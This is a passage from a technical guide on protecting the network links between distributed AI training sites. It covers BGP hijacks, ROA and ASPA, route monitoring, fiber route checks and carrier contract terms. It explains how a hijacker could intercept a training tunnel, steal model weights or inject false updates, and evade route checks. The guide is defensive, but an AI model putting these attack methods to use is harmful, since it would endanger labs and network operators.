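| August 30, 05:45 | Hetzner announces the /24 again, and the false route soon disappears |
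| August 31 | Hetzner acknowledges the hijack to Softaculous |

The false route's path ended in 6204, 62390 and 24940. AS6204 is the transit provider that passed the route to the rest of the internet, and AS62390 is NexonHost, a Romanian hosting company. AS24940 is Hetzner, which had not sent the announcement, so its number at the end of the path was a forged origin.

Hetzner had a route origin authorization (ROA) for its block, a signed record of which AS may originate the block and how small the announced pieces may be. Networks that use origin validation drop announcements that conflict with these records. Hetzner's ROA let AS24940 announce anything from the whole /16 down to a /24. The false route had the right origin and a permitted size, so it passed validation.

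Softaculous measured the spread with data from 368 routers that share their routes with a public collector. At the peak, 74% of them sent traffic for the /24 through NexonHost, and every one had the false route at some point. But the first wave was less continuous than the timeline suggests. In Softaculous's ten-minute snapshots, more than half of the routers had the false route for only a little over four of the 12 hours. The true figure may be higher, because Virtualizor warns that the snapshots can miss routers when a route keeps appearing and disappearing. The second wave was nearly continuous.

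A short burst of hijacking was enough to get the certificate. Websites use certificates to prove their identity, and many certificate authorities will issue one to anybody who can show control of a site's domain. The attacker applied to Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, and the hijack sent the authority's automated check to the attacker's server. The certificate, which covered 26 names, was in the public logs 33 minutes after the false route appeared.

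Let's Encrypt tries to prevent this by checking from five places on the internet and issuing a certificate only if enough of the checks agree. This works when a hijack reaches only part of the internet. In August, no other /24 competed with the false one, so it spread so widely that most of the checks gave the wrong result.

Customers' machines that checked for an update during the hijack connected to the attacker's server, which presented a valid certificate. They installed the malicious package because Softaculous's update software did not check packages for a signature. The package gave the attacker full control of machines that run other people's virtual servers. Softaculous believes that the package reached only a handful of servers, but the company can't list them because the requests never appeared in its logs. One hosting company, AlbaHost, found the package's changes on 5 of its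 34 machines.

Nobody has publicly established who sent the announcement. Ipregistry considers it possible that NexonHost's operator did it deliberately, that someone broke into a router, or that a NexonHost customer with BGP access was responsible.

### Forged company papers in July 2025

A hijacker needs a provider that will pass on the false route. *RPKI vs social engineering* (APNIC, 2026) describes an attacker who got a provider by forging company documents. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, investigated the case with LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, after someone hijacked some of LACNIC's own addresses in July 2025.

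The attacker posed as a small internet provider with an AS number from Indonesia's registry, using forged papers and a domain name similar to the provider's. A multinational transit provider accepted the papers and opened a BGP connection for that AS number. The attacker then used the connection to announce other networks' addresses with forged origins.

The three known hijacks took place over four days and lasted about 20, 15 and 5 minutes. The first sign was a complaint from a user whose emails left the server but never arrived. The complaint came late in the evening and the problem looked like a routine fault, so LACNIC's staff planned to investigate the next day. The investigators first suspected the small provider, then learned that it was another victim. Once they confirmed the fraud, the transit provider closed the connection.

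APNIC compares the short bursts to tests of how far a false route will spread. A lab could miss such a test, since a five-minute hijack may end before anyone reads the alert. The attacker could also impersonate the lab to a transit provider that the lab has never dealt with. The lab should keep its contact details current in the address registry so that a careful provider can call to check whether the request is real.

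### What a hijacker could do to a tunnel

If two sites exchange updates through an encrypted IPsec tunnel and someone hijacks the second site's addresses, packets from the first site go to the hijacker. Packets from the second site still arrive normally unless the hijacker also hijacks the first site's addresses.

The hijacker can discard the packets, which cuts the tunnel, or record them and forward them to the real site over a path that still works. In the second case, the tunnel stays up, perhaps with a longer delay, while the hijacker collects ciphertext and sees when the sites exchange updates and how much they send. Without the keys, the hijacker can't read the packets or change them unnoticed.

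After the tunnel is cut, the gateways will normally try to set up a new one and prove their identities again. The hijacker's machine now answers at the second site's address. If the first gateway accepts that machine's proof of identity, the two will agree on new keys, and the hijacker can read everything the first site sends.

With enough bandwidth, a hijacker who successfully posed as the central synchronizer in the decoupled version of DiLoCo could collect the whole model within 24 steps, or about two minutes at five seconds per step. The hijacker could also send back false updates, which the first site would accept as genuine.

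### How the two ends should identify each other

| Proof of identity | What a hijacker needs to pass as a site |
|---|---|
| Certificate from a public authority | Control of the traffic to the site's domain for long enough to pass the authority's check |
| Certificate from the lab's private authority | The authority's signing key, the site's own private key, or a way to trick the lab into issuing a certificate |
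| Each gateway's public key, preinstalled at the other end | The private key stored in a gateway |
| Secret shared by both gateways | The secret, stolen from either end or guessed |

Public certificates are a poor choice for a training tunnel because an attacker can use the hijack itself to pass the domain-control check and obtain one. Their advantage is that strangers can verify them, which the lab doesn't need because it controls both ends.

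For two or three sites, preinstalled public keys are probably the best option. Staff can exchange the keys in person or over a channel they already trust, and no outside organization can issue a substitute. Replacing keys by hand is tedious with many sites, so a larger network may need a private certificate authority. The lab should keep the authority's signing key offline or in tamper-resistant hardware, since anyone who steals the key can impersonate every site.

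A private authority can be as weak as a public one if the gateways still trust public authorities. Some gateways come with a list of trusted public authorities, which the lab has to remove. The private authority must also not identify a machine by connecting to its public address, because a hijack could mislead it just as one misled Let's Encrypt.

A shared secret is safe only if it is long and random, because a hijacker who answers a gateway's connection attempt can record the exchange and test guesses against it offline.

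Gateways also need to know which certificates have been revoked. If they get this list from a server on the internet, a hijacker can block access to it, and a gateway must then either refuse the connection or accept a certificate that may have been stolen. A lab with few sites can avoid this problem by copying the list to each gateway over a private channel.

Some supporting services, such as a website for suppliers, still need public certificates. The lab can publish a record in the domain name system (DNS) that allows only its own account at one certificate authority to obtain them. This should help if the hijacker has not also taken over the lab's DNS servers. The lab should also watch the public certificate logs for its own domain names. Softaculous could have learned of the false certificate from these logs more than 11 hours before Hetzner stopped the first wave.

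Encryptors should accept new software only if its signature matches a key already in the device. This check would have stopped the August package from installing, even though the certificate was valid.

### Exact ROAs and origin validation

If Hetzner's ROA had authorized only the /16, networks using origin validation would have dropped the false /24. The IETF, which writes internet standards, advises against ROAs that also permit smaller blocks, except in certain circumstances. Madory argues that an exact ROA would have limited the false route's spread enough for Let's Encrypt's checks to block the certificate. Hetzner had made its ROA exact by September 3.

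As Everywan notes, the loose ROA also helped Hetzner recover, because its own emergency /24 was valid immediately. If the ROA had allowed only the /16, Hetzner would first have had to publish another ROA for the /24 and wait for networks to load it.

A lab can avoid this trade-off by putting its tunnel gateways in a /24 that it always announces as a /24, with an ROA for exactly that size. A hijacker could then usually announce only a block of the same size. Routers would choose between the two routes mainly by business preference and path length, so probably only some parts of the internet would use the false one.

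An ROA works only if other networks check it, and far more networks sign their routes than check them. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) counts 774,585 IPv4 routes with a valid ROA out of 1,089,146. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that publishing ROAs carries little risk, but operators often put off validation for fear of dropping legitimate traffic. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) gives estimates of validation from research cited by RIPE Labs.

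| Measure | Share | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 routes with a valid ROA | 71.1% | December 5, 2026 | APNIC |
| All routes with a valid ROA | 70.3% | September 28, 2026 | IPinfo |
| Origin validation worldwide, in tests of users' connections | 26.6% | Published March 2026 | APNIC |
| Networks fully protected by origin validation | 12.3% | Published July 2026 | Ipregistry |
| Networks that do not validate at all | 36.2% | Published July 2026 | Ipregistry |
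| Networks with an ASPA record | 2.89% | September 2, 2026 | Ipregistry |

A year earlier, 54.0% of all routes had a valid ROA. Much of the increase came from China, where the share of IPv4 addresses in valid routes rose from 3.7% to 83.0%.

Validation seems to work better than the low adoption figures suggest. A large carrier that drops a false route also keeps it from many smaller networks that don't check routes themselves. IPinfo found that a typical invalid route reached two of the routers that supply public route collectors, compared with 596 for a typical valid one. However, those routers belong mostly to large networks, which may be more likely to validate than the networks that ordinary users connect through.

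Origin validation works best against announcements with the wrong origin. In June 2025, an unauthorized network announced the addresses of several DNS root servers, which computers use to look up internet names. For about 90 minutes, some queries in its region went to impostor servers. According to IETF's *Preventing Internet Route Hijack with SIDRops Technology* (2025), origin validation at the neighboring networks would have stopped the attack from the start.

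The main gap is a forged origin on a block of permitted size. Large carriers may have other gaps even if they validate. In a talk reported in *False Immunity* (Mattke, 2026), Cloudflare engineer Bryton Herdes described how customers of Lumen and Zayo inadvertently weaken the carriers' validation by announcing very small blocks to steer their traffic.

Networks also accept routes that have no ROA, for good reason. In a comment on APNIC's account of the 2025 case, the routing engineer Job Snijders pointed out that if a registry lost its ROAs by mistake, networks that required them would cut everyone off.

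### ASPA

With Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a network publishes a signed list of its transit providers so that other networks can check whether a path is plausible. On the August route, the first step from the origin was from Hetzner to NexonHost, as if NexonHost were Hetzner's transit provider. If Hetzner had published its list, a network using ASPA could have rejected the route because NexonHost would not have been on it. But Hetzner had not published a list, and few networks would have checked the route against it.

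ASPA could have exposed the July 2025 fraud in two places. The small provider's list would have included its local upstream provider but not the multinational one. The attacker also used other networks' numbers as forged origins, and those networks' lists would not have included the small provider.

A hijacker can try to get around ASPA by inserting one of the victim's real providers into the path. APNIC (2026) notes that this lengthens the path, which makes networks less likely to choose it, and that it works only if the next network to be checked has no ASPA record. But a longer path doesn't hurt a hijacker who announces a smaller block. If Hetzner had published an ASPA record but kept its loose ROA, a hijacker might still have found a path that worked, so a lab should use both ASPA and exact ROAs.

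A hijacker can also get around ASPA by leaving its own number out of the path and pretending to be the victim. The neighboring network knows which AS it is connected to, so it can easily catch this by checking that this AS's number comes first. Herdes, Walters and Zhang (2026), in *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*, tested 14 of the largest backbone networks by sending them announcements from Cloudflare with the wrong first number. Seven accepted them, including Lumen, Verizon and Zayo, and seven rejected them, including AT&T and Cogent. The results may not apply to every connection these carriers have. A buyer can ask its carrier to enforce the check.

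ASPA adoption is growing quickly from a very low level. APNIC (2026) counted records for about 0.5% of networks at the start of the year and 2.89% in September. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that the standard was still a draft. Publishing a record is worth the small effort, but a lab should not yet count on other networks to use it.

### Provider filters

A transit provider can keep a list of the address blocks each customer may announce and reject any other announcement. This filtering would have stopped the August hijack at AS6204 without anyone having to adopt a new standard. Instead, AS6204 accepted the route and passed it to 16 neighboring networks, which also accepted it.

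Filters depend on how well the provider checks customers before adding them to the list. In July 2025, the transit provider accepted forged papers, and it might have opened a filter based on the same papers. APNIC advises providers to call the contacts in the registry, look for recently registered or similar domain names, and reject letters of authorization because they are easy to forge.

A lab can choose a transit provider with strict filters, but those filters mainly stop the provider's other customers from hijacking the lab's addresses. The lab depends on filters at companies it has no contract with to stop hijacks by anyone else.

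### Route monitoring

Monitoring can shorten a hijack but does not prevent one. Services that collect routes from many networks can alert the lab when someone announces a smaller block inside its address space or when its block appears behind an unfamiliar network. A lab that rents addresses can monitor the provider's whole block as well as its own part.

Forged origins make these alerts harder to interpret. NexonHost and Hetzner already exchanged some traffic directly, according to Ipregistry, so a system that looked only for new neighbors could have missed the August hijack. Madory points to a stronger clue: almost every collector received the new /24 only through NexonHost, a small hosting company. *A System to Detect Forged-Origin BGP Hijacks* (Holterbach, Alfroy and colleagues, 2024) describes DFOH, a monitor built specifically for forged origins.

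Route collectors may miss very short or local hijacks. Alerts must also travel over a network that the hijack can't affect, because an email to a server in the diverted address block may go to the attacker.

### Private interconnection

The lab can remove the public route. If both sites use the same carrier, that carrier can sell the lab a private routed service whose addresses do not appear in the public routing table. Two carriers can offer something similar if they connect directly and agree to keep the traffic off the internet. Outsiders then have no public route to hijack, although a mistake or an intruder inside a carrier's network can still redirect the traffic.

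The link loses this protection if its service fails and switches to the public internet. A lab that wants such a backup should use the same keys and route monitoring for it as for a permanent internet tunnel, and test both before it needs the backup.

### Responding to a hijack

A hijack may first appear as a failed tunnel, even though staff at both sites confirm by telephone that their equipment is working. If the hijacker forwards the traffic, the tunnel may stay up, but with a sudden change in delay. Repeated authentication failures from the correct address are a more serious sign, since someone else's machine may be answering there. Public tools such as RIPEstat can show, usually within minutes, whether a new route has appeared for the address block.

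If authentication fails, the sites should stop synchronizing at once, and nobody should bypass the check or install a replacement key sent over the affected connection. If the tunnel is still up and both ends have the right preinstalled keys, the contents are safe for now, but the lab must decide whether to let the hijacker keep recording the encrypted traffic. A lab using the decoupled version of DiLoCo can pause the exchange more easily than one that synchronizes at every step.

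The lab should set a limit on how long the sites train separately. The first wave in August lasted almost 12 hours, or about 8,600 steps at five seconds each. That is 360 times the interval that Douillard and colleagues used. Beyond the limit, it may be safer to continue training at only one site and give the other a fresh copy of the weights afterward.

The lab can then work through these steps to get its addresses back:

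1. Contact whoever announces the block. A lab with its own addresses can act immediately, but one that rents them needs a number for network staff who answer at night. Softaculous had to escalate repeatedly before Hetzner acted.
2. Announce a block at least as specific as the hijacker's, after making sure that an ROA permits it. If both announcements are already /24s, the lab can't go smaller and depends more on the next two steps.
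3. Ask the transit provider carrying the false route to drop it. If that provider doesn't respond, ask the larger networks that accept its routes.
4. Move the tunnel to spare addresses from another provider. The gateways should already have these addresses and the keys for them, so that staff don't have to set them up during an attack.
5. Keep the new announcement in place after the false route disappears. In August, the hijacker returned less than six hours after Hetzner withdrew its /24.

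Before synchronization resumes, the lab should get any false certificates revoked, change passwords that staff used on diverted services, and check every device that downloaded software during the hijack. The sites can then confirm each other's keys by telephone and compare checksums of the last weights they both held, in case one of them accepted a false update.

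## Checking that the link follows the agreed route

Public monitoring tools can usually show a BGP route change within minutes, but no public source shows when a carrier moves a private circuit to another fiber. A lab can test the route before accepting the link and watch the delay afterward, but neither check proves where the cable lies. The lab depends on the carrier's maps for that, and carriers' standard terms give customers few rights over the route.

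### How a path changes after purchase

Carriers move circuits between fibers to free up capacity or retire old equipment, a practice they call grooming. *ASR Grooms and Rolls*, a guide from the regional carrier Fidium, limits the switchover to between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m., Monday to Thursday, so a short evening outage may mean that a circuit has moved. Verizon's *Wavelength Services Solution +* (2025) lets the carrier reroute wavelengths "entirely at its discretion" unless the customer has ordered a mandatory route.

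Automatic restoration moves circuits much faster. With Verizon's optional mesh restoration, switches look for spare links after a failure and typically move the traffic in under 300 milliseconds. The traffic normally returns to its usual path once the repaired link has worked for 12 minutes.

A dark fiber link changes route only when someone physically works on the cable. A crew repairing a break may splice in a new length, and a road project may force the owner to relocate the cable. A tender from ICN, a state network, requires suppliers to pay for any relocations and repairs.

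The carrier may also change owners during the contract. A Singapore state-owned company took control of Global Crossing in 2003, followed by Level 3 in 2011 and CenturyLink (now Lumen) in 2017. A 15-year IRU signed early in 2003 would have spanned all three changes. A sale doesn't move the fiber, but the new owner may shift circuits onto its own cables or run them from another control room.

### Tests before accepting the link

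The lab should first get as-built maps of the working path and every backup. These maps show where crews actually laid the cable. It should also get a list of the huts and larger buildings on each path and their owners. Staff can then visit a few huts and compare the paths to find shared trenches.

On dark fiber, the next step is to test each span, the stretch of fiber between two amplifiers, with a reflectometer. This instrument sends pulses of light into a strand and times the reflections to find the strand's length and the position of splices, connectors and breaks. The example link has 14 spans, so a pair of strands needs 28 traces, or 56 if the lab tests from both ends.

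One model for this test is *Enterprise Infrastructure Solutions (EIS)*, a contract from the General Services Administration, which buys services for US agencies. The contract requires a reflectometer test of every dark fiber and a written report with the traces. It allows a fusion splice to lose up to 0.05 decibels. A tap that diverts 1% of the light causes slightly less loss than that, so it could pass as an acceptable splice. The traces are more useful as a baseline, because a later test can show a splice that was not there before.

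The lab then measures the delay, has the traffic switched to each backup in turn, and measures the delay again after each switch. These tests also show whether the encryptors reconnect properly.

| Check | Buyer of dark fiber | Buyer of wavelengths |
|---|---|---|
| As-built maps | Carrier supplies them; lab can compare them with its traces | Carrier supplies them, if it agrees to |
| Huts and their owners | Lab can visit the huts where it has amplifiers | Only the carrier has the full list |
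| Reflectometer traces | Lab can make its own | Only the carrier can make them |
| Delay | Lab can measure it | Lab can measure it |
| Switch to every backup | Lab can do it if it runs both paths | Carrier makes the switch; lab measures the result |

A managed fiber customer can ask to watch the carrier test the strands before lighting them.

Mesh restoration makes the last test impossible to complete, because the switches choose a path from whatever spare links are available at the time. A lab that cares about the route should buy two circuits without automatic restoration, each on a fixed path, and switch between them itself. Verizon promises 99.5% availability for an unprotected circuit and 99.99% for one protected end to end in its service level agreement. If two unprotected circuits each achieved 99.5% and failed independently, both would be down at once for about 13 minutes a year.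 The expected downtime would be much longer if they shared a trench, because one cut could sever both.

### What the delay shows

Light takes about 4.9 microseconds to travel 1 km through ordinary fiber. Over the 1,100 km of the example link, that comes to 5.4 milliseconds one way and 10.8 for the round trip. If the lab measures a round trip of 14 milliseconds, the signal takes 7 each way. At 4.9 microseconds per km, that means about 1,430 km of fiber, 330 km more than agreed.

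The lab should not accept the link until the carrier explains the difference, but the cable may still be where the carrier promised. Several things can lengthen the delay:

- Crews leave loops of spare cable at splices, and the strands twist inside the cable. If this adds 3% to the length, the round trip grows by about 0.3 milliseconds.
- Some older routes have spools of special fiber in the huts to correct distortion of the signal. At a typical 14 km per 80 km span, the example link would have about 190 km of it, which adds 1.9 milliseconds.
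- Transponders, encryptors and switches need time to process the signal. The lab can measure its own equipment by connecting the two ends directly before installation, then subtract the result.
- The two directions may take different paths. A round trip of 14 milliseconds also fits 1,100 km out and about 1,760 km back. To tell these apart, the lab needs synchronized clocks at both sites.

The estimated distance also depends on the assumed speed. GSA's formula for delay on Ethernet services uses 0.6 times the speed of light, or about 5.6 microseconds per km, and adds a delay for each router. At that speed, 14 milliseconds would imply only 1,260 km, and the apparent detour would be half as long. The lower figure of 4.9 microseconds per km is better for checking a route because it includes only the delay in the glass.

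A measured delay sets a firm limit on how far the path can stray. If the two sites are 900 km apart in a straight line, a 1,100 km path can deviate from that line by at most about 316 km at the midpoint, and a 1,430 km path by at most about 556 km. If the shortest possible path through a barred country were 1,500 km, its round trip would take at least 14.7 milliseconds, so even the suspicious reading of 14 milliseconds would rule that country out.

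In *Alibi Routing*, Levin, Lee and colleagues (2015) used this reasoning to prove that internet traffic had avoided a region. They sent packets through a trusted relay far from the region and checked that the round-trip time was too short for the packets to have passed through both the relay and the region. The proof works because an attacker can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. They require a safety margin because delays fluctuate, and they found that the method works poorly when the sender or receiver is close to the region.

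A link between Detroit and Buffalo can run through Ontario or along the south shore of Lake Erie. The round trip would take about 4.0 milliseconds over the 410 km Canadian route and 5.8 over the 590 km American one. If the carrier promised the American route and the lab measures 4.0, the circuit almost certainly runs somewhere else. A reading of 5.8 is much weaker evidence that the carrier kept its promise, because a longer path through Ontario, or a coil of fiber in a hut, could produce the same delay. A reading of 4.0 is also less conclusive if the link might use hollow-core fiber, because light travels nearly 50% faster in it and would cover the American route in about the same time.

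A correct delay also does not rule out copying. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that someone on the path could copy the packets and deliver them to the forbidden region later. *What's (Not) Validating Network Paths* (2018), a survey of ways to verify routes, therefore considers the method better suited to avoiding regions that might alter or drop traffic than regions that would only listen.

Measuring delay is most useful for detecting changes after the link opens. Slack and fixed equipment delays stay much the same from day to day, so a sudden change usually means someone has moved the circuit or altered the equipment. A jump of 0.1 milliseconds in the round trip corresponds to about 10 km of fiber. The lab can measure delay continuously by sending small test packets alongside the training traffic, but this won't detect a move to a path of the same length.

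### Contract terms on the route

**Fixed routes.** A customer usually has to order a fixed route separately. Verizon's *Wavelength Services Welcome Kit* lists mandatory routes, route diversity and custom routing as options on an older long-distance service. A mandatory route on the current service specifies places the circuit must pass through. Even Verizon's route diversity option, which keeps two circuits on their original routes, specifies those routes only by the carrier buildings where circuits connect, so the cables between the buildings may still overlap. A lab should ask for the contract to include a map of the actual cable.

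GSA's definition of separate access routes is a good starting point for keeping two paths apart. It requires the routes to be at least 30 feet (9 m) apart and to share no telecommunications offices or building entrance. Where the cables cross, they need two feet of vertical separation and their own steel or concrete casing. Thirty feet should protect against one excavator cutting both paths, but not against a flood or landslide.

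**Barred countries.** The contract should list the countries that the circuit may not enter and apply the list to both working and backup paths. Outages are the hard case, because Verizon can ignore a mandatory route while it restores service and promises only to return the circuit to the agreed route afterward.

Even the US government accepted a similar exception when the Singapore state-owned company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing. The security agreement attached to the FCC's *Organizational Charts* for the deal required the carrier to keep its domestic infrastructure in the United States and generally barred it from routing domestic traffic abroad. But the carrier could use foreign routes "to avoid network disruptions", or to save money under policies that an outside auditor had approved.

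A lab that wants an absolute ban on routes through certain countries has to write into the contract that the circuit stays down if the only remaining path crosses one of them. If the lab holds its own encryption keys, a brief detour may do less harm than the outage, so the lab can reasonably accept an exception for named countries.

**Notice before moves.** GSA's contract lets an agency name a place or route for the carrier to avoid. The carrier must supply a map within 30 days of setting up the route and again after each change, and it must get the agency's approval before reconfiguring the route. These are the strongest terms among the published examples, but they cover only the access circuit between the agency and the carrier's network. On a link between training sites, that circuit may be a few kilometers out of 1,100. A lab should ask for the same terms over the whole distance, with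 an exception for emergency repairs.

Under its route diversity terms, Verizon periodically checks circuits and tries to correct any that have moved. It promises to tell the customer only if it cannot restore the route within 60 days of discovering the problem. The customer then has another 60 days to disconnect without a termination charge. If Verizon restores the route on day 59, it does not have to tell the customer that the circuit moved. A lab should insist on notice within a day of discovery.

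Carriers already know how to protect particular circuits from accidental moves. Under FCC rules on emergency calls, companies with older circuit-based networks can meet the standard for physical diversity by tagging the circuits, keeping them physically separate and auditing them every year. The tag is a warning to technicians not to move a circuit without checking. A lab can ask its carrier to tag the lab's circuits, audit them every year and send it a copy of the results.

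**Compensation.** Delay guarantees are a weak substitute for a fixed route. Verizon sells one as an option, based on an estimate it makes before the sale. If the finished circuit's delay exceeds the estimate, the customer can cancel without early termination charges. To have the delay checked later, the customer has to release the circuit for a test that may interrupt service, and the result depends on Verizon's own measurement. Verizon gives no credit if it fixes the delay within 60 days. After that the credit is half a month's charge, rising to a full month's charge after 120 days, when the customer can also cancel for free. The guarantee does not apply while a protected circuit is on its backup path.

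On a mailing list for network operators, Tom Beecher suggested a stronger clause, under which the customer pays nothing while a circuit is off the agreed path. A participant signing as ytti (2019) asked who was selling such a product and doubted that a carrier would offer it unless the price covered the risk. A large buyer may get this clause, but a lab renting one wavelength should probably concentrate on prompt notice and the right to end the contract.

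The carrier should tell the lab about any planned change of ownership as soon as it legally can, and the contract should bind the new owner to the same route, barred countries and notice periods. The lab also needs the right to leave without penalty if the new owner is unacceptable. On a prepaid IRU, it needs a refund for the unused years as well, or it would lose that money by leaving. These terms should also cover a sale of the carrier's parent company, because the carrier may keep its name and license after such a sale.

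### When to review the route

A yearly review is a reasonable minimum. These events should trigger one sooner:

- The delay, light loss or error rate changes, or the signal drops briefly, and the carrier cannot match it to a known job.
- The carrier repairs, relocates or grooms part of the route. The lab then needs a new map and, on dark fiber, new traces of the affected spans.
- The carrier, a hut or a leased stretch of fiber gets a new owner, or one of the owners files for bankruptcy.
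- The carrier or one of its equipment suppliers reports a break-in.
- A country on either path changes its interception law.
- The lab replaces its encryptors, lets another company hold the keys, or starts sending something more valuable over the link.

Most reviews can be narrow. A repair near one hut does not require new traces of all 14 spans, but a merger may justify repeating every acceptance test once the new owner starts combining the networks.

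### Who can stop the traffic

The network engineer on duty at each site should be able to stop the traffic at once, using the lab's own switch or encryptor. Asking the carrier to do it takes longer and fails if the intruder is in the carrier's control room. The engineer should not need permission from the training team, which has a reason to keep the run going. Restarting can require two people, one from network operations and one from security. False alarms will waste some training time.

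If the lab holds the encryption keys, the engineer can usually call the carrier about an unexplained detour before stopping traffic. If the carrier holds them, a person may react too slowly, because the whole model can cross a 20 Tb/s link in under a second and automatic restoration can move the circuit to a new path even faster.

The lab can program its equipment to block training data after any loss of signal until test packets show a delay within the agreed limit. This check would lengthen a 300-millisecond interruption to perhaps a few seconds. It would not detect a new path of the same length, and it would not help on a protected circuit that constantly sends a copy of the data down both paths.
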